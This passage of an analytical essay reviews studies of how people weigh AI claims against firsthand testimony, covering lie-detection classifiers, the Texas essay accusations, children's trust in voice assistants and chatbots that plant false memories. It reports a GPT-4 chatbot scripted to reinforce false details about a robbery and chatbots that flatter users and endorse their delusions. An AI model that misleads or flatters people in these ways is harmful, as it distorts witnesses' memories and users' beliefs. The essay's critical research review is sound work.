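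All the scenarios were hypothetical, and the students chose whom to ask without seeing an answer from either source. Someone who reads an AI's claim that a fiddler has a criminal conviction, by contrast, already has an answer and must decide whether to believe it. The human adviser in the scenarios also had no firsthand knowledge of the matter. Students who think of a criminal record as a factual question might consult an AI system first, but they wouldn't necessarily keep believing its claim after the fiddler denied it.

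*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) seems to contradict the idea that people favour AI on factual matters. In the study, 285 American adults read advice on decisions such as paying off debt or buying travel insurance. They rated expert-style advice above AI-style advice on nine of ten measures, including trust and willingness to follow it. However, the researchers wrote up the same facts, figures and recommendation in three styles, and none of the advice came directly from a financial planner advising a client.

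The AI style was neutral and impersonal, the expert style was professional and based on general principles, and the forum style was chatty and drew on personal experience. One group of participants saw labels that matched the styles, another saw no labels, and a third saw wrong labels, such as "Certified Financial Planner" on advice in the AI style. Even without labels, people rated the expert style higher on eight of the ten measures, so their preference was in large part for the writing rather than for human experts.

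Labels had smaller and less consistent effects. Compared with no label, wrongly labeling AI-style advice as human raised ratings of how well it suited the situation by 0.42 standard deviations. But the correct AI label raised the same ratings by 0.40, so people may have liked having any label. The human label also raised the overall quality rating for AI-style advice, which is better evidence that a human label can help.

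The forum style is the most relevant to firsthand testimony because it presented the adviser as someone who had been through something similar. People found it easier to read than the AI style, but they thought its source less knowledgeable, by 0.19 standard deviations, and were no more willing to trust or follow it. Personal experience evidently added little to their trust, which may have been sensible because someone else's experience with debt is weak evidence about what a different borrower should do. A musician's knowledge of his own criminal record, by contrast, bears directly on whether he has a conviction.

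Kapadia and colleagues' results are compatible with Maier and colleagues', though they appear to conflict. Maier and colleagues compared a real chatbot, which wrote at length and affirmed people's plans, with ordinary participants who wrote little. Kapadia and colleagues compared a deliberately impersonal style with polished professional advice of similar length. Whether AI does better than humans in such studies depends heavily on which AI system and which humans are compared, and a witness differs from both a planner and a stranger hired online.

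### Why feedback is often missing for claims about people

Jones and colleagues found that people became warier of a bad chatbot only when they learned the right answers. They point out that people rarely learn the right answers so promptly in ordinary life. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they have trouble noticing mistakes. The results of career or financial advice may take years to appear and may have many causes, and some historical and interpersonal questions are never settled.

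When a claim is about a particular person, the listener's decision can also prevent them from learning whether it was true. If a festival books a musician despite an AI accusation, the organisers may learn from meeting him or from his agent that the accusation was false. But if they book somebody else, they won't find out, and may even think the AI summary saved them from a scandal. People are therefore less likely to discover mistakes that make them avoid someone than mistakes that make them trust someone, so they may underestimate how often the system makes false accusations.

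The musician could supply the missing feedback only if he learned of the accusation, and the organisers would then have to decide whether to believe him. In the experiments, the correct answer came from the researchers' software, and participants had little reason to doubt it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback often comes from sources people don't fully trust. The musician's denial would be an example. An organiser who already believes the AI system may take the denial as further evidence that the musician is dishonest, rather than as evidence that the system made a mistake.

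Feedback showing that a chatbot had been right on other subjects could make people more likely to believe its false answers. In Experiment 4, GPT-5 persuaded people in 90% of fifth conversations if it had been right in all of the first four, and in 55% if it had been right in half of them. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5's good record increased its influence even though its fifth answer was equally likely to be right or wrong. In Experiment 1, a chatbot with a perfect record persuaded unsure students of a false answer 96% of the time.

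Outside the laboratory, accurate answers about train times or tax forms could likewise make a user too confident in a chatbot's claims about a stranger. Suppose, for illustration, that the chatbot is right 99% of the time when the user can check its answers, but only 60% of the time about little-known people, when the user can't. A user who assumes 99% accuracy in both cases would put the odds that a claim about the musician is true at 99 to 1, when they are really 3 to 2.

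## Claims about another person

A chatbot that gives correct train times may still have no information about a stranger's past. To tell these cases apart, a user needs some idea of who is in a position to know what, which children seem to acquire gradually.

### Children and the experimenter's favourite colour

*Children's trust in and learning from voice assistants* (Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch, 2022) studied 40 children aged four or five and 40 aged seven or eight. Each child heard answers from an unfamiliar voice assistant and from a human whom the experimenter introduced as her friend. They answered several kinds of question, including some about general facts and some about the experimenter. *Phone a Friend or Ask Alexa?* (Streble, Gregg and colleagues, 2020), which seems to describe the same experiment, gives the colour of a kiwano fruit and the experimenter's favourite colour as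 examples. After each answer, the child judged whether it was correct.

The older children trusted the assistant more about the fruit and the friend more about the experimenter. The younger children had no clear preference about the fruit, but they trusted the assistant more about the experimenter, although the friend was the better source. Girouard (2021) adds in *Is the Device Always Right?* that younger children attributed more human-like characteristics to the assistant, so perhaps they thought of it as another acquaintance.

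That explanation is doubtful. In a second experiment, 80 more children chose which source to ask, and their choices changed with age in the same way. Those choices weren't related to what the children believed each source could know, or to whether they had a voice assistant at home.

The friend in these experiments could know the experimenter's favourite colour only from conversation or from seeing what the experimenter wore. The experimenter knew it best, but she wasn't one of the two sources, so no child had to choose between her claim and the machine's.

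In *Can we Google That?*, Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2024) asked 205 children aged four to twelve whether the internet, Google and Amazon's Alexa could answer various questions in real life. In one example, Marian asks Alexa when her friend's birthday is, and Alexa gives a date. Older children were more likely than younger ones to think these sources could answer questions about celebrities, such as where the actress Emma Stone was born, and less likely to think they could answer questions about ordinary people. This is sensible, because far more has been written about a film star than about Marian's friend. MacIsaac is famous enough for readers to expect good information about him, but not so famous that a search for his surname finds only him.

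A criminal conviction partly fits both of the older children's categories, because it is a fact about a particular person and also a public record. An adult who has learned to rely on machines for facts and on friends for information about people could apply either part of that rule to the accusation against MacIsaac.

If people treat a claim about another person as a factual matter, they may not examine the AI's reasons closely. In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 310 children aged four to six to choose between a voice assistant and a human on science questions. The human was another child in one experiment and a teacher in the other. Some explanations were circular, for example that lights turn on because somebody turned on the switch.

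Most children preferred the assistant in both experiments. When the alternative was another child, they endorsed the assistant about as readily when its explanations were circular as when they weren't. The quality of the explanations mattered more when the alternative was a teacher, and when the teacher gave the better ones, children were evenly divided on who was better at answering science questions. But the comparison favoured the assistant, because each child heard about the device they knew best, while the teacher was shown only as a picture.

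Children, like the students in the previous section, can prefer a source without trusting it more. Goldstein, Gattei and Calero (2026), in *Children’s learning preferences for platforms and human informants*, asked 123 fourth- and fifth-graders how they would learn about earthquakes and about "blickets", a made-up word. Children chose Google, books and similar sources 74% of the time. But those who chose a person rated the trustworthiness of the answers they expected at 6.1 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.1 for those who chose the other sources.

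Children often prefer a human when the question is about themselves. In *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, Murugavel and Girouard asked 125 children aged 7 to 14 whom they would consult about their own health. The children chose a doctor over a chatbot 98% of the time but an ordinary grown-up only 60% of the time, so most of the preference for a doctor was for medical expertise.

Very young children may also forgive human mistakes more readily. In *Living in a digital ecology*, Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025) taught new words to 180 Chinese preschoolers, who trusted voice assistants and robots only if they had been accurate before but trusted humans even after mistakes. Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026), in *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, found that three-year-olds hesitated to favour a competent robot over an incompetent human, while five-year-olds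 favoured the robot. PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* describes a study in which children who had met a reliable robot were more likely to attribute mistakes to the human. None of these robots made claims about a person, but someone like MacIsaac would find it hard to convince a listener who assumes that any disagreement must be the human's error.

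### When a machine calls someone a liar

An AI system can contradict a person without any information about the facts, by classifying their statement as a lie based on its wording. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, studied how such verdicts affect accusations. They asked online participants to describe something they intended to do the following weekend, then to write a false statement about an activity they didn't intend to do. Participants earned £2 if a later reader believed the false statement. The researchers used 1,536 of these statements to train and test a classifier that labels statements as true or false, and it labeled 67% of them correctly.

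Next, 2,040 Americans each read one statement and judged whether it was true, earning £0.50 if they were correct. They knew that half the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the author money. The researchers divided them into four groups of 510. The first group had no algorithm, and the second always saw an algorithm's verdict. The third could buy the verdict for £0.05, and the fourth could try to buy it but never received it.

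This experiment is closer than the advice experiments to a choice between a machine and firsthand testimony, because people were describing their own plans and the classifier sometimes contradicted them. But the classifier had no evidence about anyone's weekend beyond the statement itself. A mock trial in which jurors weighed an AI system's report of a crime against the defendant's alibi would be closer still to MacIsaac's situation, because each side would have some evidence about what happened.

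The counts below follow from the percentages that von Schenk and colleagues report. Each group judged 255 honest statements and 255 lies.

| Group | Accusations | Against honest authors | Against liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 98 (19%) | 58 | 40 |
| Everyone saw the verdict | 155 (30%) | 61 | 94 |
| Verdict for sale | 162 (32%) | 79 | 83 |
| Verdict for sale but withheld | 118 (23%) | 63 | 55 |

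Without an algorithm, people were reluctant to accuse anyone and no better than chance at picking out the liars. When everyone saw the algorithm's verdict, accusations rose by more than half, and nearly all the additional ones were against liars. This comparison makes the algorithm look a little better than it was, because the group without it had done slightly worse than chance, quite possibly through bad luck. If that group's 98 accusations had been split evenly between liars and honest authors, 49 honest authors would have been accused, and the increase to 61 with the algorithm would be more noticeable.

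The effect was much larger among people who asked for the verdict. In the group that could buy it, 160 people did. The classifier labeled the statement a lie for 106 of them, and 90 of those (85%) made an accusation, compared with 40% of people who saw a "lie" verdict without asking for it.

People who asked for a verdict may have been slightly more suspicious to begin with, but that can't explain most of the increase to 85%. In the group where the researchers refused requests, people who had asked made accusations 28% of the time, compared with 21% for those who hadn't, a gap that could be due to chance.

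Von Schenk and colleagues think that people who wouldn't have asked for the verdict ignored it when they saw it. The numbers fit. Suppose 31% of readers respond like the buyers, and the other 69% make accusations 20% of the time whatever the classifier's verdict. The accusation rate after a "lie" verdict would then be:

0.31 × 85% + 0.69 × 20% ≈ 40%

That is the rate among people who saw the verdict without asking for it. But the average could also have been 40% if every reader had given the verdict moderate weight, so the match doesn't show which explanation is right.

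An AI Overview appears whether or not anyone wants it, and some readers may give it little attention. Someone who types "has he ever been convicted?" into a chatbot is more like the people who paid for the verdict. The community members who found the claim about MacIsaac could fit either description, since they may have been checking his past or just looking up the fiddler who was coming to play.

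### How many honest people the classifier flagged

The classifier was better at recognising lies than honesty. It flagged 81% of the lies but also 47% of the honest statements. Applied to 1,000 statements, half of them true, it would give these results:

| | Flagged as a lie | Passed as true |
|---|---|---|
| 500 lies | 404 | 96 |
| 500 honest statements | 235 | 265 |

Of the 639 flags, 235 (37%) would be wrong. If readers made accusations after 85% of the flags, as the buyers did, they would accuse about 200 honest authors.

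The researchers arranged for half the statements to be lies. If only 100 of 1,000 statements were lies, the classifier would flag 81 of them and 424 of the 900 honest statements, so 84% of its flags would be wrong.

A "lie" verdict from this classifier has a likelihood ratio of 0.81 divided by 0.47, or about 1.7. In the festival example, the listener still put the chance that the musician had a conviction at 27% after he denied it. If a classifier with the same error rates flagged the denial as a lie, that chance should rise to about 39%, which is far too low for an organiser to treat the matter as settled.

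### Reluctance to accuse

Most people who saw a "lie" verdict without asking for it still didn't make an accusation, although 63% of these verdicts were right and following one raised their expected bonus by about 13 pence. They knew that the algorithm did better than humans on average, but they didn't know how often its "lie" verdicts were right. They may also have thought that such a small gain wasn't worth the risk of costing an honest stranger part of their pay.

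*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes the same tendency in its title. "Incorrectly" is fair if the aim is to get as many judgements right as possible. But someone who thinks accusing an honest person is much worse than believing a liar can reasonably ignore an AI's accusation that is probably right.

This reluctance might not help a musician much. In the experiment, the only way to act on a suspicion was to accuse the author, but a festival organiser can book somebody else and may feel no guilt about a decision the musician never hears of.

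### Chatbots as lie detectors

Von Schenk and colleagues built their classifier from BERT, an early Google language model, using statements they collected in January 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Anyone can now paste a person's denial into a chatbot and ask whether the person is being honest.

Early chatbots mostly answered that people were telling the truth. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) found that language models judged 67% to 99% of statements true, depending on the model and the prompt. Humans judged 59% to 64% of them true and were right only 50% to 53% of the time.

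*Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, believed people less often than other models did but still more often than humans did. Several advanced models recognised true statements well and lies poorly, which the paper describes as sycophantic. That word seems wrong for a model that believes a third party, since the user may want it to disbelieve that person. A chatbot that believes nearly everyone is also fairly unlikely to disbelieve an honest person's denial.

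But chatbots don't believe people equally in every setting. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, with over 19,000 simulated judges (Michigan State University, 2025). Giving some judges personas, such as an FBI agent or an undergraduate, made no meaningful difference. The model was most accurate, at 57.7%, when judging people's statements about their feelings toward friends. It tended to believe those speakers, but it tended to judge people as lying when it watched interrogations about cheating.

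In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) then tested whether theories of deception would help models detect it. They gave four language models 700 statements, including hotel reviews, court testimony and interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game. Each model judged every statement under seven theories, with and without passages from the research literature. Accuracy averaged 54.6% across 39,200 judgements, and the passages made no difference.

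The theory that the models were instructed to use had little effect on their accuracy, which ranged from 51% to 59%, but a large effect on how often they called people liars. Models using truth-default theory, which holds that people are mostly honest, judged 12% of statements to be lies. Models using the verifiability approach, which holds that honest people offer details that someone could check while liars avoid them, judged 68% of statements to be lies. A model's judgment that someone lied could therefore depend on an instruction unrelated to that person.

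The verifiability approach is sensible for judging an alibi but risky for judging a bare denial, because a man with no convictions has no court case to cite as a checkable detail. The study's closest examples of such denials are the cheating interviews, where accuracy ranged from about 30% to 73% depending on the theory. At the lower end, the chatbot's conclusions were wrong more often than right.

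If half the statements were lies, the overall averages imply that the models flagged about 46% of the lies and 37% of the honest statements. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.25, so a flag would raise the festival listener's estimated probability of a lie from 27% to 32%. A chatbot could justify its verdict with a persuasive paragraph, which might raise the listener's estimate much further.

Other programs seem to do considerably better. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 3,653 models and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% when half the statements are lies. Large language models were slightly less accurate than simple statistical ones, perhaps because researchers mostly prompted them instead of training them for the task.

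There are good reasons to doubt that the 74% accuracy would hold for a musician's denial. Most of these programs judged texts from the collection they had learned from, and accuracy fell by about five percentage points on a different collection. In some studies it fell to chance when the kind of lie changed. The most commonly reused collection pairs real TripAdvisor reviews with fake ones written by paid online workers, so a program could score well by recognising where a review came from. Only about 12% of the reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify. Loconte and colleagues also call for more research on denials, since most studies so far are about invented stories.

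They searched the literature only up to March 2025, and Markowitz and Levine's four models didn't include the strongest now available. Newer chatbots may well be better at this. But an honest man and a liar can both write "I have never been convicted of anything", and even a skilled reader can't tell from that sentence alone who is lying. Markowitz and Levine note that the best ways to detect a lie are evidence and confessions, both of which their task excluded. A capable chatbot would help an organiser more by looking for court records and checking whose they are than by analysing how the musician phrased his denial.

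### The Texas students

In 2023, an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce used ChatGPT to judge whether his students had written their own essays, which the students knew firsthand. Inside Higher Ed reports that he pasted the essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. He then emailed the class that everyone would receive an X, for "incomplete", and that those he found guilty would get a zero. A Reddit user wrote that the university was withholding his fiancée's diploma after she had graduated, and that she had never heard of ChatGPT before.

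ChatGPT wasn't designed to detect AI-written text, and it couldn't search its conversations with other users. It could only produce a plausible answer, as it did when the lawyer asked it to confirm that the invented court cases existed. A "yes" from ChatGPT would be evidence against a student only if it gave that answer more often about its own writing than about other people's. Asking ChatGPT whether it wrote an essay may have seemed reasonable because it sounds like a request for firsthand testimony, and a human ghostwriter who admitted writing an essay would be a strong witness.

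Texas A&M University-Commerce gave a milder account than the first news reports. It said that no students failed the class or missed graduation because of the issue. Some had a temporary grade of X while the instructor worked with each of them to determine whether they had used AI. By the time of the statement, several students had been cleared and had received their grades, one had come forward to admit using ChatGPT in the course, and several others had chosen to write a new assignment.

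The admission doesn't show that ChatGPT could recognise its own writing. If ChatGPT says it wrote every essay it sees, it will be right about any student who did use it. The statement also refers to the student's use of ChatGPT "in the course", which may not include the essays that the instructor tested. The students who wrote a new assignment may have been guilty, or they may have wanted their grades quickly and couldn't prove that they had written the old one. Some innocent sub-postmasters pleaded guilty in the Horizon cases for a similar reason, though they had far more to lose.

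The instructor seems to have trusted the chatbot first and heard the students' side afterwards. He couldn't have learned much from their denials alone, but each student could offer evidence that ChatGPT lacked, such as earlier drafts, notes or an explanation of why they had made a particular argument. If he had asked for this evidence before announcing any grades, he wouldn't have needed to ask ChatGPT.

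## Claims about one's own memories and feelings

The Texas student who had never heard of ChatGPT would have been hard to persuade that it wrote her essay. People are less sure about a robber they saw for a few seconds, or about whether they feel nervous or excited, so a machine's claim may change their own account before any listener has to choose between the two.

Suppose a witness to a robbery remembers no tattoo on the robber, but a police chatbot mentions one and the next day she reports it. Her memory may have changed, so that she now pictures a tattoo when she thinks of the robber. She may still remember no tattoo but report one to avoid an argument. Or she may have treated the chatbot's claim as evidence, reasoning that the police have better information than she got from a glimpse. If the police later admit that the chatbot was wrong, she can return to her original account if she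 was only avoiding an argument or trusting the police, but she may be unable to if her memory has changed.

Psychologists draw a related distinction between false beliefs and false memories (Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists implant false beliefs to understand how human memory fails*). A person can be confident that something happened without being able to recollect it.

### A police chatbot and a robbery video

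Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery at a shop. After a short game of Pac-Man, one group answered no questions, while the others answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One question was about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

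Some participants answered these questions in a written survey, and others answered an "AI police chatbot" that followed a fixed script. In a third version, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to comment on each answer and reinforce the false details. Everyone then took a memory test, and nearly all took it again a week later. The percentages below are shares of the five false details, so 36.4% means people accepted 1.8 of them on average.

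| Questioning after the video | False details accepted at once | False details accepted a week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that commented on answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The scripted chatbot and the survey asked the same questions, and the difference between them on the first test could easily be due to chance. The comments made a clearer difference, but a human interviewer could make the same comments. Psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, who has studied false memories for decades and worked on this experiment, told The Atlantic in *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality* that slipping falsehoods into a seemingly unrelated question is a powerful technique for both humans and AI systems. The study had no human interviewers, so it can't show that people doubt what they saw more readily when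 a machine misleads them than when a person does.

In one exchange, the chatbot mentioned a robber with a tattoo, and the eyewitness replied that they weren't sure there was one. There was no tattoo, but the chatbot said the reply didn't match "the records we have", though only a small percentage of people had noticed the tattoo. The eyewitness later reported having seen it.

The remark about other people gave any participant who believed the chatbot good reason to discount their own memory. If only 10% of witnesses notice a tattoo that is there, then 90% will remember no tattoo, and so will nearly everyone who watches a robber without one. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.9, so remembering no tattoo is hardly any evidence that the robber didn't have one.

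But the test asked whether participants had seen a tattoo. Someone who had only inferred it from the police records should have answered no, so a "yes" suggests that the participant's memory had changed, that they were agreeing, or that they read the question loosely. Asking where people had learned each detail would have helped to separate these possibilities, but Chan and colleagues didn't do so. They also counted even the most hesitant answer on the "yes" side of a seven-point scale as a false memory.

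The second test makes politeness a less likely explanation, because people took it in a separate online survey long after their contact with the chatbot. They may still have wanted to be consistent with their earlier answers. False memories also nearly doubled in the group that nobody had questioned, perhaps because the first test had introduced the idea of a tattoo. This narrowed the gap between that group and the one with the commenting chatbot from about 26 percentage points to 16.

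Chan and colleagues report that people in the commenting chatbot's group were about twice as confident in their false memories as people in the unquestioned group (1.02 versus 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 3). But any false memory scored at least 1, so the 0.48 average must include zeros for people who had none. The difference therefore partly reflects how many people had false memories, not just how confident they were in them.

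Chan and colleagues found no reliable relationship between how trustworthy people found AI and how many false details they accepted. This counts against deference to a trusted machine as the explanation for the results, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest relationship.

### False details in ordinary conversation

A police interview is an unusual setting, and most people talk to chatbots about things they have read. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) gave 180 people an article to read and then assigned them to one of five groups. Two groups read an AI-generated summary of the article, and two discussed it with a chatbot. In each pair, the AI was honest with one group and mixed false points in with true ones for the other. The fifth group had neither a summary nor a chatbot.

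Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that the articles covered elections in Thailand, drug development and shoplifting in Britain. People who had talked with the misleading chatbot remembered the most false points and the fewest true ones. The misleading summary increased false memories only slightly, and the increase could be due to chance.

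The researchers asked whether each point had appeared in the original article. This is a better test than Chan and colleagues' because someone who believed a false point, but remembered that it came from the chatbot, should have answered no. However, a reader who had forgotten a paragraph might still have answered yes by inference, sensibly assuming that the chatbot had described the article correctly. The misled group was also the least confident in its answers, which fits guessing better than vivid false memories. Participants were remembering a text, so none of them had firsthand knowledge of a Thai election or a theft.

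People can also forget what they did themselves. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), participants came up with ideas and elaborated on them, sometimes with an AI system's help, and later tried to remember who had contributed what. When the AI system had supplied only the idea, the odds that they correctly remembered who had written the elaboration were 65% lower than when no AI was involved. For someone who would otherwise be right 90% of the time, accuracy would fall to about 76%. Participants also overestimated their accuracy. If a student accused of using ChatGPT did use it for parts of an essay, she may therefore be honestly mistaken about which parts are hers.

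Warnings offer some evidence about whether people are reasoning or have forgotten where a detail came from. *Unavoidable Social Contagion of False Memory From Robots to Humans* (2023) describes a social robot that gave people false information and warned them that it had reservations about what it said. A single warning didn't reduce false memories. Frequent warnings about specific items made people more cautious in general, but some of those items still became false memories. Someone who treats the robot's claims as evidence should give less weight to the ones it says it doubts. The result fits better with people remembering the item and forgetting the warning, much as Hovland and Weiss's students seem to have forgotten that a claim came from Pravda.

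Evidence from pictures is harder to interpret. The MIT Media Lab describes a 2025 experiment in which 200 people looked at images and later saw either the same images or versions that AI had edited or animated. Those who saw videos made from edited images had about twice as many false recollections as those who saw the originals again. But a photograph is normally a better record than memory, so it is sensible to trust one over a vague recollection unless there is reason to suspect editing.

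### Machines and human witnesses

People also change one another's memories. In an example from *Online misinformation can distort witnesses' memories*, a witness who saw a grey coat may testify that it was brown after hearing this from another witness. Psychologists call this memory conformity. An experiment can show whether a machine has more influence than a fellow witness only if it includes both.

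*In search of a Goldilocks zone for credible AI* (Allan, Oren and colleagues, 2021) reports three experiments with 296 volunteers. Participants looked at household scenes for 30 seconds or two minutes, then answered questions such as whether a kettle was black or grey. Before they answered, the screen underlined the option supposedly chosen by a partner who had also viewed the scene. Some participants believed the partner was another person, and others that it was an AI system trained to interpret images. In both cases the researchers had generated the partner's answers.

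In the first experiment, participants followed their partner more when they had seen a scene only briefly or when they believed the partner was right eight times in ten rather than six. They followed the AI and the human to a similar extent. Yet those with an AI partner rated their own memory as less reliable by comparison, even though both partners were right only half the time. As in the charity experiment, a higher opinion of the AI didn't clearly affect behaviour. The difference in ratings shrank when the partner gave a likelihood with each answer and disappeared when those likelihoods were accurate.

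This pattern is roughly what one would expect of people using the partner as extra evidence. Suppose a participant is 65% sure that the kettle was grey, and the partner chooses black. If the partner is right eight times in ten and its errors are independent of hers, the odds of black are:

(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.35 / 0.65) ≈ 2.2 to 1

She should switch. With a partner who is right six times in ten, the odds are only about 0.8 to 1, and she should keep her answer. If participants were merely going along with the partner, their agreement wouldn't obviously depend on the partner's accuracy in this way. But the partner's choice was on the screen while participants answered, so the experiments can't show whether anyone's memory changed. Testing that would require asking participants again later, without the partner. *Side- and similarity-biases during confidence conformity* notes that people can retain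 memories adopted from others for up to seven days after the social influence ends.

Allan and colleagues' experiments come unusually close to a choice between an AI and a firsthand witness, because the supposed human partner had seen the same kettle. But each participant had only one kind of partner, so nobody had to choose between an AI and a human who disagreed. The AI had also supposedly viewed the scene itself, unlike a chatbot that relies on what others have written.

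In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025) compared ChatGPT with untrained adults when neither was trying to mislead. They showed a video to 78 children aged six to eight, who then answered questions from either ChatGPT or an adult. The chatbot's questions drew less false information overall, but ChatGPT also asked fewer questions, and the amount of false information per question was about the same. A researcher asked the children ChatGPT's questions, so the study compared the questions and did not test the effect of a machine's authority.

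A well-designed chatbot may even protect a witness's memory. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, mock witnesses gave a first account to a chatbot, to a person, or not at all. A week later, both groups that gave an account remembered more, and more accurately, than the group that hadn't. So the harm in Chan and colleagues' experiment probably came from misleading questions and flattering comments, which developers can avoid, rather than from talking to a chatbot about a crime.

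Witnesses may also ask a chatbot to help them write a statement. Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Me What I Missed*, had 28 people do this after watching a 36-second video of an apparent robbery. About half used ordinary GPT-4, and the rest used a version that asked open questions based on guidance for interviewing eyewitnesses. Both groups later scored about 24 out of 50 on a memory test. No group wrote unaided, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-4 helped or harmed participants' memories.

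People who used ordinary GPT-4 judged the intruder more harshly. This was the only significant difference among four kinds of judgement, and the sample was very small, so it could well be due to chance. The statements people submitted are more informative. Some people wrote their own and asked GPT-4 to tidy the language, while others submitted one that GPT-4 had written entirely. A police officer reading one of these statements would have trouble separating what the witness saw from what GPT-4 added, and might treat all of it as firsthand testimony.

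### Being told how one feels

People usually grant one another first-person authority over their own feelings, partly because feelings leave no record to check, unlike a robber's tattoo, which a video can confirm. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018) points out that users can compare an algorithm's reading of their emotions with what they feel, but may be unable to judge a medical diagnosis. One might therefore expect users to ignore an algorithm that gets their feelings wrong.

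In *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), however, Hollis and colleagues found that the way a system described sensor readings significantly influenced how people rated their own emotions. They gave 64 participants feedback from a sensor that measured electrodermal activity (changes in how well the skin conducts electricity). The system presented this activity as a sign of being "alert and engaged" to some participants and "stressed" to others, and gave a third group no interpretation. Participants described ways of testing the system but deferred to it anyway.

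Skin conductance rises with sweating, which can accompany either excitement or stress. The sensor could therefore give people accurate information about their bodies, but the researchers chose whether to label it "engaged" or "stressed". In a separate survey of 188 people, many expected such systems to measure emotional experience objectively. Someone with that expectation would treat the label as extra evidence, and some participants did override their own judgement because they believed the system had privileged information about their emotions. This was reasonable given their belief, but they were mistaken about what the sensor could detect.

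For the other participants, researchers can't tell from ratings alone whether their feelings changed, their opinions about those feelings changed, or they were just agreeing with the sensor. Behaviour might give a clue, as in the snake experiment. Researchers could also tell participants that the label was arbitrary and ask them to rate their emotions again. If participants quickly returned to their original ratings, that would suggest they had been relying on the sensor as evidence.

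People who are confident about their feelings seem harder to sway. *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025), a study of smartwatch users, reports that they trusted themselves over the watch when they were certain how they felt. But data suggesting a worse state sometimes worried them, and a few felt that positive readings invalidated their negative emotions. The sample was small, but the worried users show how a reading can change the feeling it is meant to measure. A calm man whose watch reports stress may become anxious about the reading. His honest report of how he feels would then appear to confirm a reading that was wrong when the watch produced it.

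According to the theory of constructed emotion, labels may do more than cause worry, because an emotion arises partly from how a person categorises bodily sensations. A racing heart can become fear or excitement depending on the concept they apply. *Mirror Ritual* (2020) describes an interactive mirror based on this theory, which is meant to help viewers construct their emotional state rather than to detect an existing one. If the theory is right, there may be no clear answer to whether a label changed the feeling or only the person's report of it. Memory is different, because suggestion cannot change the event being remembered.

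A chatbot can go further than a sensor and tell users, over many conversations, what kind of person they are. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyses real chat logs in which users expressed delusions. Many users believed the chatbot was sentient or that they had made it sentient, and chatbots often encouraged grandiose beliefs. The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages, compared with 15.3% of users' messages.

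A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which chatbots had no influence on users. This is evidence of influence in both directions, although something else, such as a change of subject, could have affected both. Unlike a watch giving a stress reading, the chatbot was often agreeing with something the user already wanted to believe. The logs contain only what users typed, so they don't show whether someone who accepted a flattering claim had come to see themselves differently, trusted the chatbot's judgement or was playing along.

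## What reported incidents and court cases show

The experiments described so far rarely let the person concerned contradict the AI. Librarians, business owners and plaintiffs have described what happened when people did so outside the laboratory. Their reports come closer than most experiments to showing how people choose between an AI's claim and firsthand testimony. But many of them, like the reports about MacIsaac, don't establish whether anyone had heard the human account before acting on the AI's.

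### Librarians and books that don't exist

Library patrons now ask for books that a chatbot invented. Eddie Kristan, a reference librarian, told 404 Media that he has had such requests since OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in late 2022, from people who didn't realise the books weren't real. The problem grew in the summer of 2025, after special editions of the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer carried a reading list that attributed invented titles to real authors. A freelancer had produced the list with AI and hadn't checked it.

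Patrons who had seen that list may have been trusting a newspaper, which normally has editors, rather than an AI system, and may not have known where the titles came from. They then sought a human account by asking someone who could check, but that doesn't show whether they accepted the answer.

Sarah Falls, a librarian at the Library of Virginia, estimates that generative AI writes about 15% of the reference questions her staff receive (Paul, *Librarians can't keep up with bad AI*, quoting Scientific American). Only some of those questions cite invented sources, and others may come from people who just wanted help with the wording. The 15% figure is also one librarian's estimate, and staff often can't be sure whether a person or a chatbot wrote an email.

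Falls said that it is much harder for her staff to prove that a unique record doesn't exist. A published book leaves traces in publishers' lists, reviews and other libraries' catalogues. An archived letter may be a single copy in a box that nobody has catalogued in detail. As an invented example, suppose that a thorough search would find 95% of real books but only 60% of real archival records. A search for something that doesn't exist always fails, so the likelihood ratio of a failed search, comparing an item that exists with one that doesn't, is 0.05 for the book and 0.40 for the record.

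| Belief that the item exists, before the search | After a failed search for a book | After a failed search for an archival record |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 31% | 78% |
| 50% | 5% | 29% |

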